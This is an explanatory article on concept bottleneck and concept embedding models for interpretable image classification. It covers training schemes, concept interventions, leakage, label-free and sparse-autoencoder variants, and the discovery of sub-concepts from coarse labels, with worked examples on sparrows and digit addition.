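# Hierarchical concept embedding models and the discovery of sub-concepts from coarse labels

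## How a concept bottleneck model explains a prediction

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that reaches its answer in two steps. From an input such as a photograph of a bird, it first predicts a set of properties that a person can name and check, such as "white throat" or "striped chest". It then computes its answer, here the species, from those predictions alone. The properties are called concepts, and the layer that holds them is called the bottleneck because the photograph can affect the answer only through that layer. An ordinary network turns pixels into a species through many intermediate numbers that have no assigned meaning, so a person who doubts the answer has no named properties to check.

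Systems from 2009 already recognised faces and animals through lists of attributes, but ordinary networks later overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the approach, named it, and gave a simple recipe for turning an existing network into a concept bottleneck model. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, survey more than a hundred works on these models, 2 of them from 2020 and 50 from 2025. More than 80% of the works deal only with images.

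The main drawback of a concept bottleneck model is that somebody has to label which concepts are present in the training images. In *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026), Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik try to reduce this work with a method that needs labels only for coarse concepts and recovers finer ones from the trained model. The model they use is a concept embedding model, a later variant that represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number.

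### Two functions and three ways to train them

Each input *x* has a list of concepts *c* and a task label *y*, the answer the model should give. The concept encoder *g* maps *x* to one prediction per concept, and the label predictor *f* maps those predictions to the model's answer. The whole model is therefore *f*(*g*(*x*)).

Training needs examples that carry both kinds of label. The standard dataset for testing is CUB, a collection of 11,788 bird photographs from 200 species, from which Koh and colleagues took 112 yes-or-no attributes. Many of these attributes are alternative answers to the same question. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) gives the example of "wing color", which becomes "has_wing_color_red", "has_wing_color_brown" and so on. The original annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the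 crows had black wings in the data, they recorded black wings for every crow. This removes a lot of noise, but it gives all training photographs of a species identical concept labels, regardless of what each photograph shows.

For *g*, they resized one layer of a pretrained image network to have one output per concept. For *f*, they used a single linear layer, which is still by far the most common choice according to Knab and colleagues. A linear layer only multiplies and adds, and a person can read its weights.

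The two functions can learn separately or together. In independent training, *g* learns to predict concepts from photographs, while *f* learns to predict species from the true concept labels and never receives an output of *g* until the model is in use. Sequential training fits *g* in the same way, then trains *f* on what *g* actually predicts, mistakes included. Joint training fits both at once by minimising a single sum over the training examples *i* and the concepts *j*:

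$$\sum_i \Big[\, L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

The term *L*<sub>*Y*</sub> is the penalty for a wrong answer, and *L*<sub>*C*</sub> the penalty for a wrong concept. The weight λ sets how much concept accuracy counts. As λ shrinks towards zero the model turns into an ordinary network whose "concepts" need not match their names, and as λ grows very large the result approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the best task accuracy while concept accuracy stayed high, which came to 0.01 for the birds. On held-out bird photographs they measured these errors:

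| Training | What *f* learns from | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concept labels | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | Outputs of a finished *g* | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | Outputs of *g* while *g* is still changing | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | No concepts | 17.5% | – |

The bottleneck lowers accuracy somewhat on birds, but joint training recovers most of that accuracy because the species penalty can then adjust the concept predictions to suit *f*. Koh and colleagues also graded arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs. On that task, the bottleneck models did about as well as the ordinary network or slightly better. Knab and colleagues find that no training scheme has since become dominant.

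### One sparrow, and one correction

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) uses a model small enough to work through by hand. The model uses six concepts to tell Le Conte's sparrow from the Savannah sparrow. The example here uses four of them, with invented numbers. Suppose the photograph shows a Savannah sparrow whose chest stripes are half in shadow. The encoder *g* returns a probability for each concept. For each species, *f* multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.

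| Concept | Probability | Weight, Le Conte's | Weight, Savannah | Adds to Le Conte's | Adds to Savannah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | 0.6 | 2 | −1 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Warm-coloured chest | 0.3 | 2 | −1 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| White throat | 0.8 | −1 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Striped chest | 0.1 | −2 | 2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total score | | | | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Le Conte's sparrow has the higher score, so the model predicts it, which is wrong. Converting the scores into probabilities in the usual way (raising *e* to the power of each score, then dividing by the sum of the results) gives Le Conte's sparrow 67%.

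The explanation is the table, which lists the concepts the model detected, the weight of each concept for each species, and the products, which add up exactly to the scores. A birdwatcher can read down the rows and see that the answer came mostly from the eyebrow and that the model made its error on the stripes. The table doesn't show how *g* computed the concept values from the pixels, such as the 0.1 for the chest.

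Now she overwrites 0.1 with 1 and lets *f* compute again. The last concept adds −2 to Le Conte's and 2 to Savannah, the totals become −1.0 and 1.9, and the probability of Savannah is 95%. This is called a concept intervention, and it requires no retraining. It can also answer what-if questions when there is no mistake to correct. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) give the example of a black bird with a black beak. Changing only its size from medium to large may change the model's answer from crow to raven. Because the intervention changes a predicted concept rather than the bird itself, the result shows how the model computes its answer, not what causes what in nature.

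In the sequential and joint bird models of Koh and colleagues, *f* receives raw scores with no fixed maximum or minimum, so a corrector can't simply enter a 1. They substituted a score near the high or low end of the training range. They also corrected related attributes together, assuming that a person who knows the wing colour can correct all the wing-colour concepts at once. They used the dataset's labels to simulate a human expert. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts cut the typical grading error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a four-level scale. The bird models needed corrections to several groups of attributes before accuracy rose much. Independently trained models responded best to corrections in both tasks, which makes sense because their *f* learned from true concept values, the same kind of values a corrector supplies. These results are somewhat optimistic, as Koh and colleagues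 acknowledge for the birds, because the simulated expert never errs.

### Explanations fitted to a finished network

The main alternative is to look for concepts inside an ordinary network after it has been trained. One common tool is a linear probe, a small classifier trained to predict, say, "striped chest" from the network's internal numbers. A related method, concept activation vectors, finds a direction among those numbers that corresponds to a concept and measures how sensitive the network's answer is to movement along it. Neither method changes the network or its training, which is an advantage if the network already exists and works well.

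In Koh and colleagues' comparison on birds, linear probes on the ordinary network got 9% of the concepts wrong, against 3% for the bottleneck models. Nothing in the ordinary network's training required it to represent those particular attributes cleanly, and apparently it did not. Even a perfect probe would only read a concept, not control it, so there is no clear way to switch off "striped chest" alone inside the network and see whether the answer changes. Correcting the concepts also has no effect on the answer in a network that predicts the concepts and the species side by side, because the species prediction does not depend on the predicted concepts.

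### What "interpretable" can mean

Knab and colleagues note that the field has no commonly accepted definition of interpretability. In practice people use the word for at least three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the model predicts the concepts correctly, that its answer depends on the concepts as stated, and that people understand them.

Correct prediction is the easiest to check, since one can compare the output of *g* with labels held back from training. But plain accuracy overstates how well a model detects concepts when most labels are negative, and most concepts are absent from most images. If 5 photographs in 100 show a crested head, a predictor that always outputs "absent" is right 95% of the time without detecting any of the crested heads.

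ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this by measuring how well the predictor ranks. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The always-absent predictor gives every photograph the same score, so its ROC-AUC is 0.5. Suppose instead that a predictor gives two crested birds scores of 0.4 and 0.2, and three uncrested ones 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The crested bird scores higher in five of the six possible crested-uncrested pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The calculation doesn't depend on a cut-off between "present" and "absent" or on the share of positives. ROC-AUC can therefore be high even when many negatives rank above the few positives. With 10 positives among 1,000 images, a ROC-AUC of 0.95 still leaves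 about 50 negatives, on average, ranked above each positive.

Good concept scores can also come from the wrong evidence. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes two checks for this. Margeloiu and colleagues mapped which pixels each concept prediction responded to and found that some were background. Raman and colleagues covered the part of the image that contained a concept, and the models still predicted values for it. Many current models use no concept labels and take their scores from CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. This saves a great deal of work, but *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) shows that a cat's "tail" score rises on pictures of its face alone, because CLIP does not clearly separate "tail" from "hair" and "muzzle". Still, concept models may rely on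 the background less than ordinary networks do. When Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto one kind of scenery for training and another for testing, the ordinary network misclassified 63% of the birds and the bottleneck models 48% to 50%.

Even though everything passes through the bottleneck, the answer can depend on more than the concepts as stated, because each concept prediction is a continuous number that can carry other information. For example, *g* might return 0.91 for "striped chest" on one species and 0.97 on another. A person would read both as "striped", but *f* could use the difference to tell the species apart. Information in a concept's representation beyond whether the concept is present is called leakage. Joint training and concept lists too short for the task make leakage more likely. Concept embeddings leave far more room for it because they represent each concept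 by a whole vector.

Interventions can expose the problem. Koh and colleagues trained one x-ray model with λ at only 0.01, which weighted the grade far more heavily than the concepts. Replacing the model's predicted concepts with the true ones made its grades slightly worse, which should not happen if the concept values mean what their names suggest. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that recent models can also bypass the bottleneck entirely because of a "linearity problem".

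There is much less evidence on whether people understand the concepts. User studies are scarce, and Knab and colleagues observe that they often test whether concept names are meaningful rather than whether people can use the explanation. Bogani and colleagues tested use by having 342 people classify ten sparrow photographs each, either alone or with help from a model that was right on eight of the ten. People working alone classified 73% correctly. Those who saw only the model's answer reached 79%, those who also saw its concepts 82%, and those who could correct the concepts 83%. Both concept groups did significantly better than people working alone, but not significantly better than people who saw only the model's answer.

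Participants seemed to understand what the concepts referred to, since they changed 33% of the wrongly detected ones and only 5% of the correctly detected ones. Yet about a third of those who could make corrections never made any. Excluding these people, the group's accuracy was 86%, barely significantly higher than with the answer alone (p = 0.049), though people who make corrections may be more careful in general. In a parallel study with 363 people and possibly fraudulent emails, where the concepts were vaguer ("time pressure", "operational tone"), corrections did not improve accuracy.

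I think the evidence shows only that concepts help people when the task is hard and the concepts are easy to see. Bogani and colleagues also limited each model to six concepts to reduce the mental load on participants, whereas the usual bird model has 112.

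## What a flat list of concepts leaves out

The 112 attributes in the usual bird model form a flat list. Each has its own label and prediction, and the model doesn't mark any concept as a kind of another. Most concept-based models still work this way, according to *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026).

A flat list is simple to build and read, but it has four drawbacks. It can lack information the task needs, someone has to label every entry, and whoever draws up the list has to choose a level of detail in advance. The model also loses what people know about how the concepts relate, such as that apples are fruit.

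### Adding two digits with two concepts

The effect of missing information is easy to calculate on MNIST-ADD, one of the test tasks in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*. Each picture contains two handwritten digits from 0 to 6, and the model must give their sum, so there are 13 possible answers. The training labels cover only two concepts, "first digit greater than 3" and "second digit greater than 3".

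Suppose a model detects both concepts perfectly and all 7 × 7 = 49 pairs of digits are equally likely. The two concepts sort these pairs into four groups. The label predictor receives the same input for every pair in a group, so it has to predict the same sum for all of them. Its best choice is the most common sum in the group.

| First digit greater than 3 | Second digit greater than 3 | Pairs in the group | Most common sum | Pairs with that sum |
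|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| No | Yes | 12 | 6 or 7 | 3 |
| Yes | No | 12 | 6 or 7 | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 9 | 10 | 3 |
| All groups | | 49 | | 13 |

When neither digit is greater than 3, for example, the sums run from 0 to 6. The most common sum is 3 (0+3, 1+2, 2+1 and 3+0), so answering 3 is right for 4 of the 16 pairs. Across all the groups, the model is right for 13 of the 49 pairs, or 27%. A model with no concepts could always answer 6 and be right for 7 of the 49, or 14%.

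The CBM that Hill and colleagues trained on this task reached 23%. An ordinary network reached 94%, so the pictures contain the information needed for the task. The CBM also detected the two concepts well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.99, so poor detection doesn't explain its low score. Its score fell a little short of 27%, probably because training doesn't guarantee the best answer for every group. Leakage could in principle have lifted the score above 27%, as it did for a concept embedding model, which reached 92% with the same two labels.

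Researchers call a concept list incomplete when even perfect knowledge of the concepts doesn't determine the label. Concept interventions can't fix this. If the label predictor receives only a yes or no for each concept, the model's accuracy stays at 27% or below even when an expert corrects both concepts on every picture. The list would be complete with 14 finer concepts, from "first digit is 0" to "second digit is 6".

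A list of *k* yes-or-no concepts has at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> combinations, so the label predictor can't give more than 2<sup>*k*</sup> different answers. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built a task from celebrity photographs with 256 classes and only six concepts. Six concepts allow 64 combinations, so a model restricted to yes-or-no values could output at most 64 of the 256 classes.

An incomplete list of concepts doesn't always lower accuracy much. In PseudoKitchens, another dataset from Hill and colleagues, the model has to name a recipe from the ingredients in a computer-generated kitchen scene. The training labels record that a scene contains fruit but not which fruit, yet the CBM still got 66% of the recipes right, against 67% for an ordinary network. Any fruit can go into the smoothie or the fruit salad, so the missing detail hardly matters.

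### The price of more detail

A longer list would leave out less, but it would also cost more to label. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) treats annotation cost as proportional to the number of concepts. By that measure, going from 2 to 14 concepts on MNIST-ADD would multiply the cost by seven, although an annotator could avoid the extra work by writing down each digit once. Real attributes rarely allow such a shortcut. The full bird dataset has 312 attributes per photograph, or about 3.7 million labels in all.

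Few people have paid for such datasets. Of the 123 papers that Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed, 72 use the bird dataset and 22 use the next most common one, on animal species. A dataset of moles and melanomas, which requires annotators with medical training, has 200 images. Much of what researchers know about concept bottleneck models therefore comes from one set of bird photographs, where some labels are missing because the body part isn't visible.

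A longer list is also harder to use. Skirzyński and colleagues give the example of a model that sorts drawings of fictional robots into two types. The robots have pointy or flat feet, and each kind of foot comes in five shapes. A list can describe the feet with one concept, pointy or not, or with ten, one for each shape. A model with the single concept can't express a rule that depends on the exact shape, but with ten, a person who only wants to know whether a foot is pointy has to check five concepts and combine them.

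A flat list can include both levels, but then people have to label both, and the model treats "pointy foot" and the five pointy shapes as unrelated concepts.

### Apples without fruit

Treating related concepts as separate facts allows a model to contradict itself. Take a flat model with the concepts "contains apples" and "contains fruit". The backbone turns a picture into a vector **h**, and the concept encoder computes each probability from **h** with separate weights:

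$$p_{\text{apples}} = \sigma(w_a \cdot \mathbf{h} + b_a), \qquad p_{\text{fruit}} = \sigma(w_f \cdot \mathbf{h} + b_f)$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training penalizes errors on "apples" and "fruit" separately, but doesn't penalize impossible combinations. Every training picture with apples is also labeled "contains fruit", so the two predictions will usually agree. They may not agree on an unusual picture, such as a green apple half hidden behind a saucepan. Suppose the sums inside σ are 1.4 for apples and −0.8 for fruit. The probabilities are then 0.80 and 0.31, so with a cut-off at 0.5, the model predicts that the picture contains apples but no fruit. These predictions are inconsistent, because apples are fruit and the probability of apples can therefore never exceed the probability of fruit.

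Correcting only one of the two concepts does not remove the contradiction. If a person sets "contains apples" to 1, "contains fruit" stays at 0.31, and the label predictor still treats fruit as more likely absent than present. If there is no fruit and the person sets "contains fruit" to 0, "contains apples" stays at 0.80. The person has to know that apples are fruit and make both corrections. Koh and colleagues supplied this kind of relation by hand when they corrected all the wing-colour attributes of a bird at once.

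Perhaps a model could learn the relations between concepts from the data. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2024) tested this on models that give each concept a vector, where related concepts should have nearby vectors. For a concept embedding model, the researchers averaged each concept's vector over all the training images that contain the concept.

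The simplest test used handwritten digits in which each digit always has the same colour. The concepts for a digit and its colour are present in exactly the same images, so each should be the other's nearest neighbour. In the concept embedding model, this was true for 87% of the concepts, with a large spread of 19 percentage points. For concept activation vectors, which are directions fitted inside an ordinary network, the figure was 100%.

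On harder datasets, Raman and colleagues compared each concept's three nearest neighbours under different conditions. The neighbours should stay the same when the model is retrained from a different random start or when slight noise is added to the data, but they should change when the noise is heavy enough to destroy the data. Concepts that push the model towards the same answer should also be neighbours. As a reference, Raman and colleagues built vectors directly from the concept labels, so that concepts which often occur together have similar vectors. On the bird dataset, both the concept embeddings and the concept activation vectors were much less stable than this reference and reflected the known relations less well.

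They then used the relations to extend an expert's corrections, with an algorithm that set each uncorrected concept to the average value of its nearest corrected neighbours. With the reference vectors, this raised accuracy on the birds when the expert had corrected between 20% and 80% of the concept groups, but with the model's own vectors it lowered accuracy by up to 10%.

I think this evidence is too narrow to show that concept embedding models do not represent relations. The experiments measure whether averaged vectors lie close together, but a label predictor might use a relation between two concepts whose vectors are far apart. Most of the relations are also between concepts that occur together, such as grey wings and grey tails, rather than between a concept and another that it includes. On a dataset of simple shapes, even the reference scored below 0.5 on two of the four measures.

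The difference between kinds of relation matters because a model can learn to encode one concept in another when the two often occur together. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, treat it as a fault if a model's "bangs" concept also encodes hair colour, because the concept may behave unpredictably on data where bangs and hair colour are no longer correlated. Apples, by contrast, are always fruit, so a model can rely on that relation in any dataset.

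Later work has mostly built on the 2024 finding without replicating it. Hill and colleagues cite it as a reason to build a hierarchy into the model, then evaluate theirs with other measures. Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik co-wrote both papers, so the citation is not independent confirmation.

### Concepts from a finished network

Several methods use CLIP to reduce the amount of labelling needed. CLIP turns images and text into vectors in a shared space, where an image and a fitting description lie close together. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) adds a bottleneck to a trained network and keeps the network itself fixed.

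The network turns each image *x* into a vector *f*(*x*). To find a direction for "stripes", they take 50 pairs of images with and without stripes, which can come from a different dataset, and fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The direction at right angles to the boundary is the concept vector *c*. If the network is CLIP itself, they don't need the images at all, because CLIP's vector for the word "stripes" can serve as *c*. The concept's value for a new image is

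$$\frac{f(x) \cdot c}{\lVert c \rVert^2}$$

which measures how far the image's vector extends in the direction of the concept. A linear layer with few non-zero weights then computes the answer from these values. The method needs far fewer labels than ordinary training. On birds, a standard CBM needed 20 times as many annotations to perform similarly.

In the 2022 experiments, eight medical concepts were enough to classify skin lesions almost as well as the original network. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70% to 52% with labelled concepts and to 60% with concepts from CLIP. To recover the lost accuracy, Yuksekgonul and colleagues added a residual path, a second linear layer that takes the whole vector *f*(*x*) as input and adds its output to the scores from the concepts. This raised accuracy with the CLIP concepts to 69%.

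The residual path defeats much of the bottleneck's purpose, because a person can correct every concept and still not influence the part of the score that bypasses them. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the residual path changed the answer only when the concept-based answer was wrong, but they acknowledge that it may dominate if the concepts are insufficient. MNIST-ADD looks like such a case. Hill and colleagues measured 16% accuracy on it without the residual path, barely better than always answering 6, and 53% with it. Most of the correct answers therefore depended on information outside the concepts.

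More recent assessments describe the same trade-off. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) notes that the residual path preserves accuracy but makes the model less faithful to the bottleneck, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts such side channels as a source of leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had already found that a related fix, adding unlabelled numbers to the bottleneck, makes interventions much less effective. Post-hoc models without manual labels have continued to become more accurate. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) reports a successor that is significantly more accurate than three competing concept models across 11 datasets.

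CLIP's text vectors work only if the network is CLIP, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that CLIP is unreliable on specialised concepts such as the "blue-whitish veil" of a melanoma.

### Concepts from a language model

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) removes the restriction to CLIP networks. A language model writes the concept list and CLIP labels the training images, so any image network can learn the concepts.

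They first ask GPT-3 which features are most important for recognising each class, what people commonly see around it, and which broader categories it belongs to. They then remove concepts whose names are longer than 30 characters or too similar to a class or another concept, as well as concepts that CLIP hardly detects in the training images.

Next, CLIP scores how well each remaining concept *j* matches each training image *i*, which gives a table of numbers *P*<sub>*ij*</sub>. A new linear layer on top of the image network has one output per concept. Let *q*<sub>*j*</sub> be the list of that output's values over all training images, and *P*<sub>*j*</sub> the list of CLIP's scores for the same concept. Training makes the two lists as similar as possible, according to

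$$\text{sim}_j = \frac{\bar q_j^{\,3} \cdot \bar P_j^{\,3}}{\lVert \bar q_j^{\,3} \rVert \, \lVert \bar P_j^{\,3} \rVert}$$

The bar means each list has been rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Cubing every number gives the most weight to the images that match the concept strongly. The method drops any concept with a similarity below 0.45 on held-out images. Finally, a linear layer learns to predict the class from the concepts, with about 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class to keep the explanations short.

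This was the first concept bottleneck model to work on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. It reached 72% accuracy with 4,505 concepts, compared with 76% for the standard network. On bird images, it reached 74%, compared with 77% for the standard network.

But the labels are only as accurate as CLIP's matching of images to text. Hill and colleagues could not get the method to work on MNIST-ADD or PseudoKitchens, even when they supplied the concept names themselves instead of using GPT-3. They don't explain why. I suspect CLIP can't reliably match a picture to a phrase such as "the first digit is 4", which combines a position and a number. A specialised matching model may help in some fields. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies a similar method to chest x-rays, using GPT-4o to suggest the concepts and a version of CLIP trained on medical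 images to label them.

Debole and colleagues tested the quality of such labels on label-free models and two other kinds that learn from vision-language models like CLIP. They gave every model the experts' own list of concepts, so that a badly written list could not explain poor results. The automatic labels still differed noticeably from the experts' labels on some tasks, and the models often reached the right answer from poor concepts. High task accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a label-free model has learned the concepts named in its explanations.

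In the first step, GPT-3 supplies broader categories for each class, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues similarly take "animal" and "canine" for "dog" from ConceptNet, a public database of relations between words. Both methods could have kept the relation between the broader category and the class, but they discard it and list the category as one more concept.

### Concepts from a sparse autoencoder

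A language model may propose concepts that the image network can't detect. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by first looking for concepts that CLIP already represents and then naming them.

To find the concepts they train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rebuilds a vector from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. It takes CLIP's vector **a** for an image and computes a strength for every dictionary entry, most of them zero. It then adds up the entries, each multiplied by its strength, to get an approximation of **a**. Training minimises

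$$\lVert \text{SAE}(\mathbf{a}) - \mathbf{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{s} \rVert_1$$

where **s** is the list of strengths. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many entries at once. None of this requires labels. Each dictionary entry, or SAE feature, is a candidate concept.

Rao and colleagues name each SAE feature by comparing its vector in CLIP's space with CLIP's vectors for the 20,000 most frequent English words and choosing the closest word. A linear layer then learns to predict the classes from how strongly each feature activates. They learn the features from one large set of images and use the same list for every later task.

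In the 2024 comparison, which used the same version of CLIP for every method, this model got 79.5% on ImageNet, compared with 75.4% for the label-free model and 80.2% for a linear layer directly on CLIP's vectors. In a test where most errors came from the background, intervening to keep only the bird-related concepts raised accuracy from 83% to 89%.

The features match human concepts less neatly than these figures suggest. In a user study, features whose vectors were far from any word often had no consistent meaning. On photographs of scenes with human-labelled attributes, Rao and colleagues measured an overlap of 18 out of 100 between discovered and labelled concepts, slightly worse than the 22 they got by searching for the attributes directly with CLIP. Users also can't choose in advance which concepts the model should have, so Debole and colleagues had to leave the model out of their tests.

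A flat list can also be too long. According to *AnyBottle* (2026), models without manual labels typically use more concepts than any task or prediction needs, which makes them harder to inspect. Its method starts from a pool of concepts, such as SAE features, and repeatedly adds the one that best explains the model's current mistakes. This produces a shorter list, but it selects concepts by how useful they are for the task, not by how they relate to each other.

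Rao and colleagues also found pairs of features with the same name. Two were called "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, the features got the right names. When they removed "bridge", the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities that each have a famous bridge of the matching kind. The autoencoder had separated two kinds of bridge without any labels, but the model has no "bridge" concept that covers both, so a person who wants to correct the model has to handle each kind separately.

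## Concept embeddings and the information they carry beyond their labels

A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept with a vector instead of a single number. With only the two coarse labels of MNIST-ADD, a CEM got 92% of the sums right, while a model restricted to yes-or-no concepts can get at most 27%. The vectors carried the extra information to the label predictor. Concept Splitting searches these vectors for sub-concepts, so its success depends on what they contain. Some researchers regard the extra information as useful knowledge about the concept, and others regard it as a fault.

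### Two vectors for each concept

As in an ordinary concept bottleneck model, a backbone first turns the input into a vector **h**. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues then compute two vectors of length *m* for each concept *i*, each with its own layer:

$$\mathbf{c}_i^+ = a(W_i^+\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_i^+), \qquad \mathbf{c}_i^- = a(W_i^-\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_i^-)$$

The function *a* keeps positive numbers as they are and shrinks negative ones. The vector **c**⁺ represents the concept as present in the image, and **c**⁻ represents it as absent. The model computes both vectors for every image, whether or not the image shows the concept.

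A scoring function joins the two vectors and turns them into the probability that the concept is present:

$$p_i = \sigma\big(\mathbf{w}_s \cdot [\mathbf{c}_i^+, \mathbf{c}_i^-] + b_s\big)$$

All concepts share the weights **w**<sub>*s*</sub> and *b*<sub>*s*</sub>, which keeps the number of parameters down. The probability then sets the proportions in which the model mixes the two vectors:

$$\mathbf{c}_i = p_i\,\mathbf{c}_i^+ + (1-p_i)\,\mathbf{c}_i^-$$

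Finally, the model joins the mixed vectors of all *k* concepts end to end, and a linear layer computes the answer from the resulting *k* × *m* numbers. In *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*, *m* is 16, so the label predictor receives 32 numbers for the two concepts of MNIST-ADD. Training minimises the same kind of sum of losses as joint training of a CBM.

A small example with invented numbers and *m* = 2 shows how a vector can hold more information than its label. The concept is "first digit greater than 3", and there are two pictures, one starting with a 4 and the other with a 6.

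| First digit | **c**⁺ | **c**⁻ | Probability | Mixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.9 | (1.8, 1.0) |
| 6 | (2, 3) | (0, 1) | 0.9 | (1.8, 2.8) |

The concept prediction is the same for both pictures, but the second entry of the mixed vector differs, and the label predictor can use that difference.

This makes the explanation harder to read than the sparrow table of an ordinary CBM, where each concept had one weight per species. In a CEM with *m* = 16, each concept has 16 weights per species, and its contribution to a species' score is the dot product of those weights and the mixed vector. The contributions still add up exactly to the score, but the same concept with the same probability can count for a species in one photograph and against it in another, and the list of probabilities alone doesn't show why.

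### Correcting a concept by switching vectors

An expert corrects a concept by setting its probability to 1 if it is present or 0 if it is absent, without needing to know what any entry of its embedding means. For example, if the model gave a probability of 0.1 to a concept that is present, the correction changes the mixture from 0.1**c**⁺ + 0.9**c**⁻ to **c**⁺ alone.

A model that has trained only on its own predictions may respond poorly to such a switch. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore make random corrections during training, a technique they call RandInt. When mixing the vectors for each concept, the model uses the true label instead of its own prediction with probability 0.25. If the concept is present, the mixture is then exactly **c**⁺, so an error in the final answer changes only **c**⁺. Errors in the concept prediction still change both vectors. Raising the probability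 beyond about 0.25 brought little improvement.

On images of birds and celebrity faces, CEMs with RandInt responded much better to corrections than CEMs without it. Once experts had set many of the concepts, CEMs with RandInt also outperformed CBMs that represent each concept with a single number. RandInt did not help the other models in the 2022 comparison.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also made deliberately wrong corrections. CEMs lost little accuracy after a few of these, while the accuracy of ordinary CBMs fell sooner. The researchers think this is probably because even the wrong vector of the pair carries information about the answer. This makes the model more tolerant of an expert's mistakes, but it also means that part of the answer doesn't depend on whether the concept is present.

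### Early evidence of meaning beyond the labels

The 2022 paper presents the extra content as a strength and supports this with several tests. One is a new measure, the Concept Alignment Score. It takes one concept's vectors for all test images, sorts them into ρ clusters of similar vectors, and checks whether the images in each cluster have the same label for that concept. For true labels *C* and clusters Π, the homogeneity is

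$$h = 1 - \frac{H(C \mid \Pi)}{H(C)}$$

where *H*(*C*) is the uncertainty about the label and *H*(*C* | Π) is the uncertainty that remains once the cluster is known. Suppose four of eight birds have white wings. If one cluster holds three white-winged birds and one other, and the second cluster holds the reverse, *h* is only 0.19. If every cluster contains birds of one kind, *h* is 1. The score averages *h* over all concepts and many values of ρ.

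CEMs scored about as well as CBMs that use a single number per concept, and better on the celebrity faces. Hybrid CBMs, which add unlabelled numbers to the bottleneck, scored up to 25% lower than CEMs on one synthetic task. But the measure can't detect information beyond the label. If the vectors for "first digit greater than 3" fall into separate clusters for 4, 5 and 6, every cluster is still pure and *h* remains 1. A high score therefore shows only that the vectors separate a concept's presence from its absence.

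In a test more directly relevant to sub-concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a CEM on bird images with labels for 28 of the usual 112 concepts, chosen at random, then fitted linear classifiers to predict the other 84 from its bottleneck. These classifiers were 94.3% accurate, compared with 91.8% for those fitted to a hybrid CBM with a bottleneck of similar size. The CEM therefore held information about concepts for which it had no labels.

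High accuracy is easy to reach on concepts that are mostly absent, so the difference between the two models is more informative than the high figures themselves. A simpler explanation for the result is that the CEM had learned to recognise species, which was its task. The usual bird labels are the same for every training photograph of a species, so a classifier that can identify the species from the bottleneck can also infer all 84 missing concepts. The CEM might represent "red throat" as a separate property, or only as something that follows from the species.

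In a two-dimensional map of the vectors for "has white wings", birds with and without white wings form two large groups, each containing smaller ones. A bird's nearest neighbours within these groups are mostly of the same species. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues conclude that the CEM learns a hierarchy, divided first by concept and then by task label. This is close to splitting a concept, except that the smaller groups are species rather than finer concepts.

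### Where the finer information comes from

On MNIST-ADD, it's possible to work out exactly why training favours vectors that hold more than their labels. Suppose one entry of the first vector holds the first digit, *d*₁, and one entry of the second holds *d*₂. A linear layer can then give each possible sum *s* the score

$$2s(d_1 + d_2) - s^2$$

This equals −(*s* − *d*₁ − *d*₂)² plus a term that is the same for every *s*, so the correct sum always scores highest. For the digits 4 and 5, the sum 9 scores 81, while 8 and 10 both score 80. One extra number per concept is therefore enough for perfect addition, and training pushes the model to learn it.

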